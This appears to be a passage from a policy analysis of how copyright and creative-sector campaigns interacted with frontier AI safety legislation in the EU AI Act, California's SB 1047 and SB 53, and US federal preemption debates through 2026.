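Negotiators agreed on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks over three days. They had reportedly settled on computing power as the dividing line between models after the first day, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act*. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The final text divides Parliament's single article into separate ones:

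| | Which models | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | All general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of training content |
| Article 55 | Models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity |

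Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, but not from the two that matter most to rights holders. If their model has systemic risk, they must meet every duty in both articles.

The copyright policy must explain how the developer complies with EU copyright law, including how it detects and respects opt-outs from the text and data mining exception. COMMUNIA, an open-culture organisation, welcomed this focus. The 13 creative federations had asked negotiators not to mention the exception, because they did not accept that it covered generative AI. They got a disclosure duty for developers, but the law treats the opt-out as a normal part of AI training.

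The summary must cover all the content used for training, whereas Parliament's version covered only protected works. Developers therefore don't have to decide which of billions of web pages are under copyright. French creators wanted a list of individual works, but the Act requires only a summary. According to a recital, which explains the law's purpose but is not itself binding, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. British copyright law does not cover training done abroad, as Getty Images found in its case against Stability AI.

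Article 55 covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers). Running 10,000 chips that each did 10¹⁵ of these a second would reach the threshold in just under 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not.

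In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory thought that only GPT-4 met the threshold, and considered the agreement a victory for big technology companies. This view had some basis, since most models were exempt from the risk assessments that Parliament had wanted for all foundation models. But the frontier-risk side considered the remaining duties the most important ones, because they applied to the models most likely to cause a catastrophe.

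### Would the rules have survived anyway?

Copyright plausibly helped to keep rules on models in the Act. If member governments had left foundation models to self-regulation, creators would probably have lost their disclosure duty too, so they had a strong reason to fight the November paper. Their organisations also had members in every EU country and were harder to dismiss as opponents of European business. In March 2024 a coalition of creators and rights holders thanked MEPs for their "essential role" (IMPALA's *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024)). This shows that the coalition had support in Parliament, but not that MEPs needed its help to defend the rest of the chapter.

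The timing supports a simpler explanation. Governments and MEPs were working on general-purpose AI well before the copyright clause appeared, and ChatGPT then made it politically difficult to leave out the largest models. Parliament adopted its position by a public vote and could refuse to approve an Act that omitted these models. With European elections due in June 2024, all sides were under pressure to agree.

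People close to the talks also gave other reasons. Bertuzzi credited Parliament with introducing the strong rules, and Stanford researchers with helping policymakers see why they should regulate models as well as applications. He also said that big technology companies had such a bad reputation in Brussels that their lobbying tended to unite politicians against them. Zenner emphasised the fair division of duties between companies. Neither mentioned copyright as a reason for the model rules, though Bertuzzi was not asked about it and Zenner's presentation was about competitiveness. Neither man was a negotiator, so memoirs by negotiators or interviews with them could still change this account.

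French creators wrote to ministers who knew their sector well, asking the government to support Article 28b. Two months later, the government opposed it. If copyright concerns could have changed a large country's position on model rules, they should have done so in France.

The copyright campaign may have made a marginal difference, particularly to Article 53. It is less likely to have saved Article 55, because negotiators could have kept a copyright summary for every model while dropping the safety tests, and the creators' letters would have given them little reason to keep the tests. Creators did more to defend the principle that developers should have binding duties than to defend any particular safety measure.

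Copyright did not crowd out those measures either. Both sets of duties reached the final text, and no public account describes a trade between them. The definition of systemic risk is unrelated to creators' income, although reframing had seemed most likely in a trilogue. The Act also dealt with labour's demands separately. MEPs won a ban on most emotion-recognition software at work, which resembles a demand in the TUC's model law. The Commission's proposal had already listed recruitment and management tools as high-risk.

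### A code in separate chapters

The Act left most of the detail to a code of practice. Developers do not have to sign the code, but they can follow it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Nearly 1,000 interested parties took part in the drafting, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, whose developers must assess dangers including loss of control, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and large-scale manipulation.

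Independent experts led the drafting in working groups. One group handled copyright and three others handled systemic risk, so a composers' society and a safety institute could follow the whole process while rarely having to discuss each other's subject. Companies put pressure on all of the drafting. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* covers a report that found large technology companies had structural advantages from early on.

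Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who co-chairs Parliament's working group on the Act, described the last months of drafting as "a slow-motion tug of war". He wrote in The Irish Times' *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI* that creators felt increasingly abandoned. The Commission answered that the Act could not go further than existing copyright law. Some members of the creative coalition had already written to the incoming commissioners to ask for "meaningful implementation" (SNEP's *Les acteurs européens de la création appellent au respect du droit d'auteur*).

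When the code came out, a broad coalition of European rights holders rejected it as a missed opportunity. They had the same complaint about the template for summarising training content, which the Commission published on 24 July. Developers use the template to give an overview of data sources and web crawlers, so an author usually can't tell from it whether a developer copied a particular book. The Commission defended both documents and considered it a good sign that 27 large AI companies had signed the code, according to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

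The French government was more positive than French creators. The Ministère de la Culture took credit for wording under which the code does not replace copyright law and developers may not train on pirate sites. These gains were modest, since training on pirated copies was already hard to defend in court.

Because the code of practice had separate chapters, a company could accept one agenda and refuse the other. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to prove by other means that it complied with the copyright and transparency rules. Meta refused to sign any of the chapters. Under Article 28b, by contrast, copyright and frontier-risk campaigners had both needed Parliament to defend a single article.

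The chapters did not cause the separation, because the December agreement had already put the copyright duties and the safety tests in different articles. Even in April 2023, the creators had asked for little that would help anyone test a model. Both groups wanted developers to be legally responsible for their models, and the Act did this. After that, neither group had much to gain from the other's priorities, such as a more detailed list of books for publishers or better biological-risk tests for safety groups.

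### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The next threat to the Act came from a drive to reduce regulation, which led the EU to amend it in 2026 with a package known as the AI Omnibus. An early round of talks failed because of a dispute over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Neither copyright nor model safety was the main obstacle. Parliament later reached a deal with member governments, with McNamara as one of its two lead negotiators (GRIP's *EU co-legislators reach provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

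Workers lost more from this package than creators or safety groups did. The amendments postponed the rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems, a category that includes recruitment software, to 2 December 2027 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026. The rules that matter most to workers were part of the original 2021 plan, but they will now apply more than a year after the Commission began enforcing the model rules, which were added later. Business pressure and slow preparation by member states seem to be the reason for the delay, since nobody has shown that the model rules took up legislative time that the high-risk rules needed.

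The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its developer to reduce a risk or remove the model from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers cover both Article 53 and Article 55, so creators and safety groups depend on the same enforcer, the Commission's AI Office. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

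That shared dependence could bring the two groups back together or make them rivals. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office had more than 125 staff in July 2026, but only 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Both groups would benefit from a larger office. If it stays small, checking whether a developer respected photographers' opt-outs could take time away from work on dangerous capabilities, or the reverse. This competition for staff time is limited because copyright lawyers and model testers do different jobs.

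So far safety has attracted more visible attention. The Hugging Face incident happened days before the new powers began, and Benifei complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out in detail who inside a company should own, monitor and check each systemic risk.

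Rights holders have meanwhile turned to national legislatures and courts. French legislators have considered a bill under which courts would presume that a developer had used a protected work, much as the twelve industry bodies requested in 2023. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale would have exempted developers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties, so developers could have used compliance with the disclosure rule creators fought for as a defence against creators' claims. Another text from the Assemblée nationale cites a Munich court's ruling of November 2025 in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. The court held OpenAI, as the model's developer, responsible for the song lyrics the model had memorised.

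## American bills: performers, unions and AI safety

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had to decide on bills from both agendas. He signed two on digital replicas and one on training data, and vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. The same legislature had passed all four in late August, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between London, Brussels and Washington. A performers' union also campaigned for a frontier-risk bill in California, and examples of this are hard to find in Britain.

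### What the union gained from the strikes

Hollywood's writers and actors both went on strike in 2023, the actors for 118 days, and AI was a major issue in each dispute. The actors' settlement required studios to get performers' informed consent before creating digital replicas of them and to pay for using the replicas, as The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) reports.

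A union contract binds only the employers who sign it, so SAG-AFTRA also wanted laws that would protect performers elsewhere. It helped draft three bills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas*. The strike had prepared the union well, because its negotiators had spent months arguing over what counts as consent, the big studios had already accepted the principle, and its members had gone without pay partly because of AI. Video game performers walked out in July 2024, again over AI, and were picketing a Warner Bros. lot the week the state Senate passed AB 2602, one of the union's main bills.

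The strike also led some members to think about AI outside their own industry. Jason Winston George, an actor on the union's negotiating team, called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" in The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*. Still, the union mostly lobbied on its own concerns. According to the same article, the union's 2024 list included 18 other AI bills, mainly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern entertainment.

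### Four bills from one session

| Bill | Main duty | Supporters | Opponents | Votes and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 | Limits contract terms on replicas of performers | SAG-AFTRA | Film studios, some technology companies | Senate 37–1; signed 17 September |
| AB 1836 | Requires an estate's consent for replicas of dead performers | SAG-AFTRA | Film studios | Senate Judiciary Committee 11–0; signed 17 September |
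| AB 2013 | Makes developers summarise their training data | SAG-AFTRA, authors, music publishers | Technology trade bodies | Passed in late August; signed 28 September |
| SB 1047 | Makes developers of the largest models guard against catastrophe | Safety groups, some unions, later SAG-AFTRA | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors, trade bodies | Senate 32–1, Assembly 48–16, final Senate vote 30–9; vetoed 29 September |

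AB 2602 makes a contract term unenforceable if the term lets an employer use a replica for work the performer could have done in person, the term does not clearly say what the replica is for, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. AB 1836 removed exemptions for film and television from an older law on dead performers' likenesses, according to SAG-AFTRA. The Motion Picture Association warned that the two bills would hinder innovation and lead to expensive lawsuits, according to KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024). OPB's *A bill to protect performers from unauthorized AI heads to California governor* (2024) reports that the association nonetheless supported the federal NO FAKES Act, so it evidently objected to the terms of these bills more than to likeness laws in general.

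From January 2026, AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. They must name the sources or owners of the datasets and disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it contains personal information. The Transparency Coalition (2024), which campaigned for the bill with SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild and the National Music Publishers Association, welcomed these duties. But an author probably could not tell from such a summary whether a developer had copied a particular novel.

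SB 1047 applied only to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the "critical harms" the bill aimed to prevent, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

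Under the final text, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut such a model down promptly before training it. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general and not retaliate against whistleblowers. In August legislators removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. After these and other changes, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

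The campaign for performers' protections does not appear to have crowded out AI safety in California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced AB 1836, also chaired the Assembly committee that examined SB 1047 in June. Her committee's analysis discussed loss of control and human extinction, and proposed making outside audits compulsory. On 2 July, AB 1836 and SB 1047 each passed a judiciary committee. In August, SB 1047 also passed the Assembly's "suspense file", a procedure in which the appropriations committee decides the fate of many costly bills on one day. This procedure is the closest California comes to making bills compete for legislative slots. The legislature had room for many AI bills, passing more than 40 that year.

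### The letters for SB 1047

SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in September, while its own bills still needed his signature. In the letter, the union described SB 1047's tests for AI-enabled disasters, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and then its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step". The union also asked its 160,000 members to support the bill.

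On 19 September, the president of the National Association of Voice Actors and a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy jointly asked Newsom to sign AB 2013 and SB 1047. In their letter (NAVA, 2024), they presented training data disclosure and safe AI development as parts of one accountability programme. With only two signatories, the letter probably had little influence, but it linked the two agendas more directly than anything the creative federations sent to Brussels.

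Five days later more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published their own letter. Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill* lists J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and the songwriter Diane Warren among the signatories, as well as SAG-AFTRA's president and chief negotiator. The signatories thanked Newsom for the replica laws but said that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". More than 180 artists had joined the campaign by its end, according to a supporters' post, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

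Not all the artists believed in the danger the bill addressed. Adam Conover, a comedian who campaigned for it, said that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the industry's billionaires were creating real risks. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a sympathetic account based on anonymous sources in the bill's campaign, said that the union's letter read as if the union would support almost any law against AI, but that the artists' letter showed more specific interest in existential risk.

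In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the policy writer Dean Ball wrote that Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, had recruited over 100 SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Ball opposed the bill, so he had an interest in making the alliance look shallow. A person in touch with the artists told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the artists' letter and that many had read the whole bill. Both accounts may be partly right, because a group of this size can include people who studied the bill and people who signed because a friend asked.

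A coalition can be useful for at least one bill without shared beliefs, but beliefs affect how long it lasts. Under Sabatier's framework, an alliance would be fragile if most of its members wanted only to weaken AI companies. The framework was better at predicting which groups would join. A performers' union and many individual artists supported SB 1047, while film studios and record labels did not campaign for it as organisations. The music publishers wrote in support of AB 2013, which could help them enforce copyright.

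### Did performers help the bill to pass?

The simplest version of this claim cannot be right, because the performers' letters came after the legislature had passed SB 1047. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records that the Senate first passed the bill on 21 May and that it had cleared both houses by 29 August. SAG-AFTRA was not among the bill's 39 registered supporters in June, most of which were safety groups, research organisations and small technology companies. The only union on that list was the Californian branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose members work mainly in health care, public services and property services.

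The strikes could have helped indirectly by getting legislators used to the idea of regulating AI, which would be what Kingdon called spillover, but this is hard to see in the votes. SB 1047 passed most easily in the spring, before legislators had passed any of the union's bills, and opposition then grew as technology companies organised. Senate votes against it rose from one in May to nine in August.

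The performers may have helped the campaign that followed. They gave a technical bill famous advocates, and Newsom had reason to listen to some of them. Abrams, for example, had donated $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Other groups from outside AI safety also joined, including the National Organization for Women and ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' group that compared the bill to laws on gun safety and online harm. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office.

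Newsom had admitted that he could be swayed, telling the Los Angeles Times that such a decision depends on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was. He vetoed the bill anyway. The letters are good evidence that performers supported the frontier-risk agenda, but their support was not enough to prevent the veto.

### Did the replica laws make the veto easier?

Newsom signed AB 2602 and AB 1836 at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters on 17 September, with the union's leaders beside him, and vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later. The Verge's anonymous source said some of the artists thought he had "played them" and suspected he wanted people to think he had signed every AI bill they cared about. Astral Codex Ten took a similar view, that he had signed less important bills to look tough on AI.

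Newsom used the other laws to defend his record. When he announced the veto, he said he had approved 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Observatory notes that the other bills mainly concerned deepfakes and likeness. Without these laws, he would have had more trouble presenting himself as a regulator.

Even if the performers' bills gave Newsom an excuse to veto SB 1047, they did not necessarily change his decision. He could sign as many AI bills as he liked, so signing theirs did not prevent him from signing SB 1047. If he hoped their bills would satisfy the union, he failed, because its leaders publicly asked him to sign SB 1047 a week after the ceremony. He also had strong reasons to veto it whatever he did for actors. Nancy Pelosi, eight other Democratic members of Congress from California and most of the AI industry opposed it. On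 30 August, SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade bodies, had warned him that it would damage innovation, the state's economy and national security. At a technology conference in September, Newsom worried about a "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers, and said he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI.

Private notes from the governor's office could still change this conclusion. If his advisers had told him that a veto would be politically safe only after he had pleased Hollywood, the replica laws would have harmed the frontier-risk agenda. An anonymous complaint from people disappointed with the outcome is weak evidence of such a plan.

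### What each bill cost, and whom

Newsom's official explanation was that SB 1047 was too narrow. In a message quoted by The Hill, he wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Supporters found this hard to believe, because they had limited the bill to large models partly to reassure its opponents, few of whom had asked for stricter rules on small ones.

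His later decisions also make the explanation less convincing. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener. Like the vetoed bill, it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was a lighter burden on developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, release a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory outside audits and ban on releasing dangerous models. It caps fines at $1 million per violation. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost for a first violation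 and 30 per cent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to develop.

Demands from the creative sector also did badly when they would have been expensive for technology companies. In August 2024 Newsom negotiated a deal that ended attempts to charge Google and Meta to fund local journalism. SAG-AFTRA had supported one of the proposed charges. The next year Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412, which went well beyond AB 2013. SAG-AFTRA (2025), which sponsored the bill with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors, explained that developers would have to tell copyright owners, on request, about the use of their works. Owners could have sued developers that refused. The bill passed its first committee in March 2025, but in July Bauer-Kahan postponed it to 2026, so it did not become law in 2025, when SB 53 did.

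The two agendas therefore had similar results at similar levels of cost:

| | Modest cost to technology companies | High cost to technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Creative-sector demands | AB 2013: signed, 2024 | Charges for journalism: dropped, 2024; AB 412: postponed, 2025 |
| Frontier-risk demands | SB 53: signed, 2025 | SB 1047: vetoed, 2024 |

The replica bills also fit the pattern. They mainly affected studios, which had already accepted consent and payment requirements in the 2023 contract, so the bills added relatively little to their obligations.

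This is the most convincing of the three explanations, but five proposals cannot prove it. Anyone who already knows which bills failed will be tempted to classify those as costly. SB 1047 failed, yet the Assembly committee's analysis called its requirements "not onerous" and said they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Developers may have feared lawsuits and the precedent more than the tests. SB 53 had political advantages besides its lower cost. It drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed it. That made it much easier for a governor to sign than SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had all fought.

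Creators were less prominent in the campaign for SB 53, and the frontier-risk side now borrowed a persuasive comparison from child-safety campaigners. In a letter of 24 September 2025, Encode (2025), formerly Encode Justice, and other groups based their case on social media, which they said had harmed a generation of young people because politicians acted too late. The signatories named in StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* are digital rights and technology accountability groups.

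Performers kept winning laws of their own. Less than two weeks after approving SB 53, Newsom signed SB 683, which strengthens protection against unauthorised use of a person's likeness. SAG-AFTRA praised him for it, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*. Replica laws may have served as a substitute for frontier safety legislation in 2024, but Newsom's approval of both bills shows that they did not have to.

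### The vote to keep state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI, including all of these, for ten years. Because Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband. States that regulated AI would have risked losing some of that money.

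The ban united groups that had seldom worked together, because it threatened something each of them had won or hoped to win:

- Musicians and record companies wanted to keep the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law of 2024 that protects people's voices against AI imitation.
- Unions, including the AFL-CIO and SAG-AFTRA, wanted states to remain free to protect workers and performers.
- Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media feared losing state laws on chatbots and online harm.
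- Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators objected to losing their powers.
- Frontier-risk groups had few state laws to defend, but states looked like their best chance of getting any. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt while Congress had no plan of its own.

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who had questioned Sam Altman about songwriters in 2023, became the central figure. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Those exemptions would have given performers and parents' groups much of what they wanted, and frontier-risk groups almost nothing.

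The compromise lasted about a day. The exempted laws would still have had to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics warned that companies would use this condition to challenge the laws in court. Blackburn withdrew her support, saying that the text could let big technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and others then proposed an amendment to delete the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July.

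The 99 votes for the amendment overstate the opposition to the ban on state AI laws. The Senate's 47 Democrats and independents needed only four Republicans to remove the ban, and once they clearly had those four, even Cruz voted for the amendment. Thom Tillis, a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, cast the only vote against it, so a leading ally of performers in Congress could still be willing to suspend state AI laws.

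This is nevertheless the best American evidence that the creative campaign helped the frontier-risk agenda. Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Blackburn, a senator with close ties to the music industry, brought down a measure that would have put the bill at risk. She could do so without caring about catastrophic harm. Creators cannot take all the credit, because she mentioned children first and several Republicans objected mainly on states' rights grounds. Without musicians, the opposition would probably still have been broad enough to defeat the measure, but Blackburn might not have led it.

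The alliance also depended on how the ban was drafted. A version that clearly spared the ELVIS Act might have kept Blackburn's support and split the coalition. Supporters of federal preemption, under which national law overrides state law, have since considered more selective approaches. At a House hearing in September 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested either a general moratorium or preemption aimed at particular kinds of law, such as those on frontier models and algorithmic bias. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that Democrats at the hearing wanted to keep state safeguards. If Congress adopted targeted preemption, performers could keep everything they had won in California while safety groups lost SB 53.

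### Preemption after the vote

Republican leaders tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill late in 2025 and failed again. On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold broadband money from some states and asked for a proposal for a national law. The proposal was to leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety, but the order gave no such assurance about laws on likeness or frontier models. Child-safety campaigners therefore gained more protection from the 2025 fight than creators or the frontier-risk side did.

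An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. New York's governor signed a frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, later that December, so the order did not stop another large state from following California.

In March 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, which made some concessions to creators (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). The White House recommended that Congress protect people against unauthorised copies of their voice or likeness, and consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law. But the administration also said that it considered training on copyrighted works lawful, and that Congress should leave the question to the courts.

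Blackburn has tried to combine these subjects in one bill. Her discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would create national rules for AI and add protections for children and creators, including liability for training on copyrighted works. It would give the technology industry relief from differing state laws but impose the copyright rule the industry most wants to avoid, and it contradicts the White House's advice on fair use. A frontier-safety provision in such a bill could pass with the rest or be delayed by the copyright dispute, as the British safety bill may have been.

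### Congress in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not settled whether AI developers need permission to train on copyrighted works. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported that month that courts were still applying ordinary copyright law to AI, with no AI-specific statute.

Creators had several bills to support. The TRAIN Act would let copyright holders check a developer's training records for their work. Blackburn, Hawley and two Democrats introduced it in the Senate in 2025, and a version followed in the House in January 2026. SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild endorsed it. Other bills, including the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, would go further and make developers liable for some kinds of unlicensed training. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*, an article for the Copyright Alliance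 (Kim, 2026), reports that Congress was busy with copyright bills before it broke up for the midterm elections.

The administration was the main obstacle to these copyright bills, and it did not appear to be trying to save legislative time for frontier safety. In September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in court, arguing that the country has a strong interest in rejecting the claim that training on copyrighted texts is unlawful. Rights holders continued to sue, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright cases in November.

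The frontier-risk agenda had advanced more through the executive than through Congress. Trump's vetting process for powerful models, set up in June, gave the agenda's supporters part of what they wanted without a new statute. Members of Congress had also introduced bills, including some on rogue AI agents. The earlier Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit their most advanced models for federal testing before release.

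Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored that act, a strong frontier bill, ten weeks after introducing a strong copyright bill, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. They had already held hearings on catastrophic harm in 2023, so they do not show copyright drawing legislators towards frontier risk, but working on one issue did not stop them from taking up the other.

Bills on preemption, copyright, replicas and frontier models all face the same deadline. Any that have not passed both houses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
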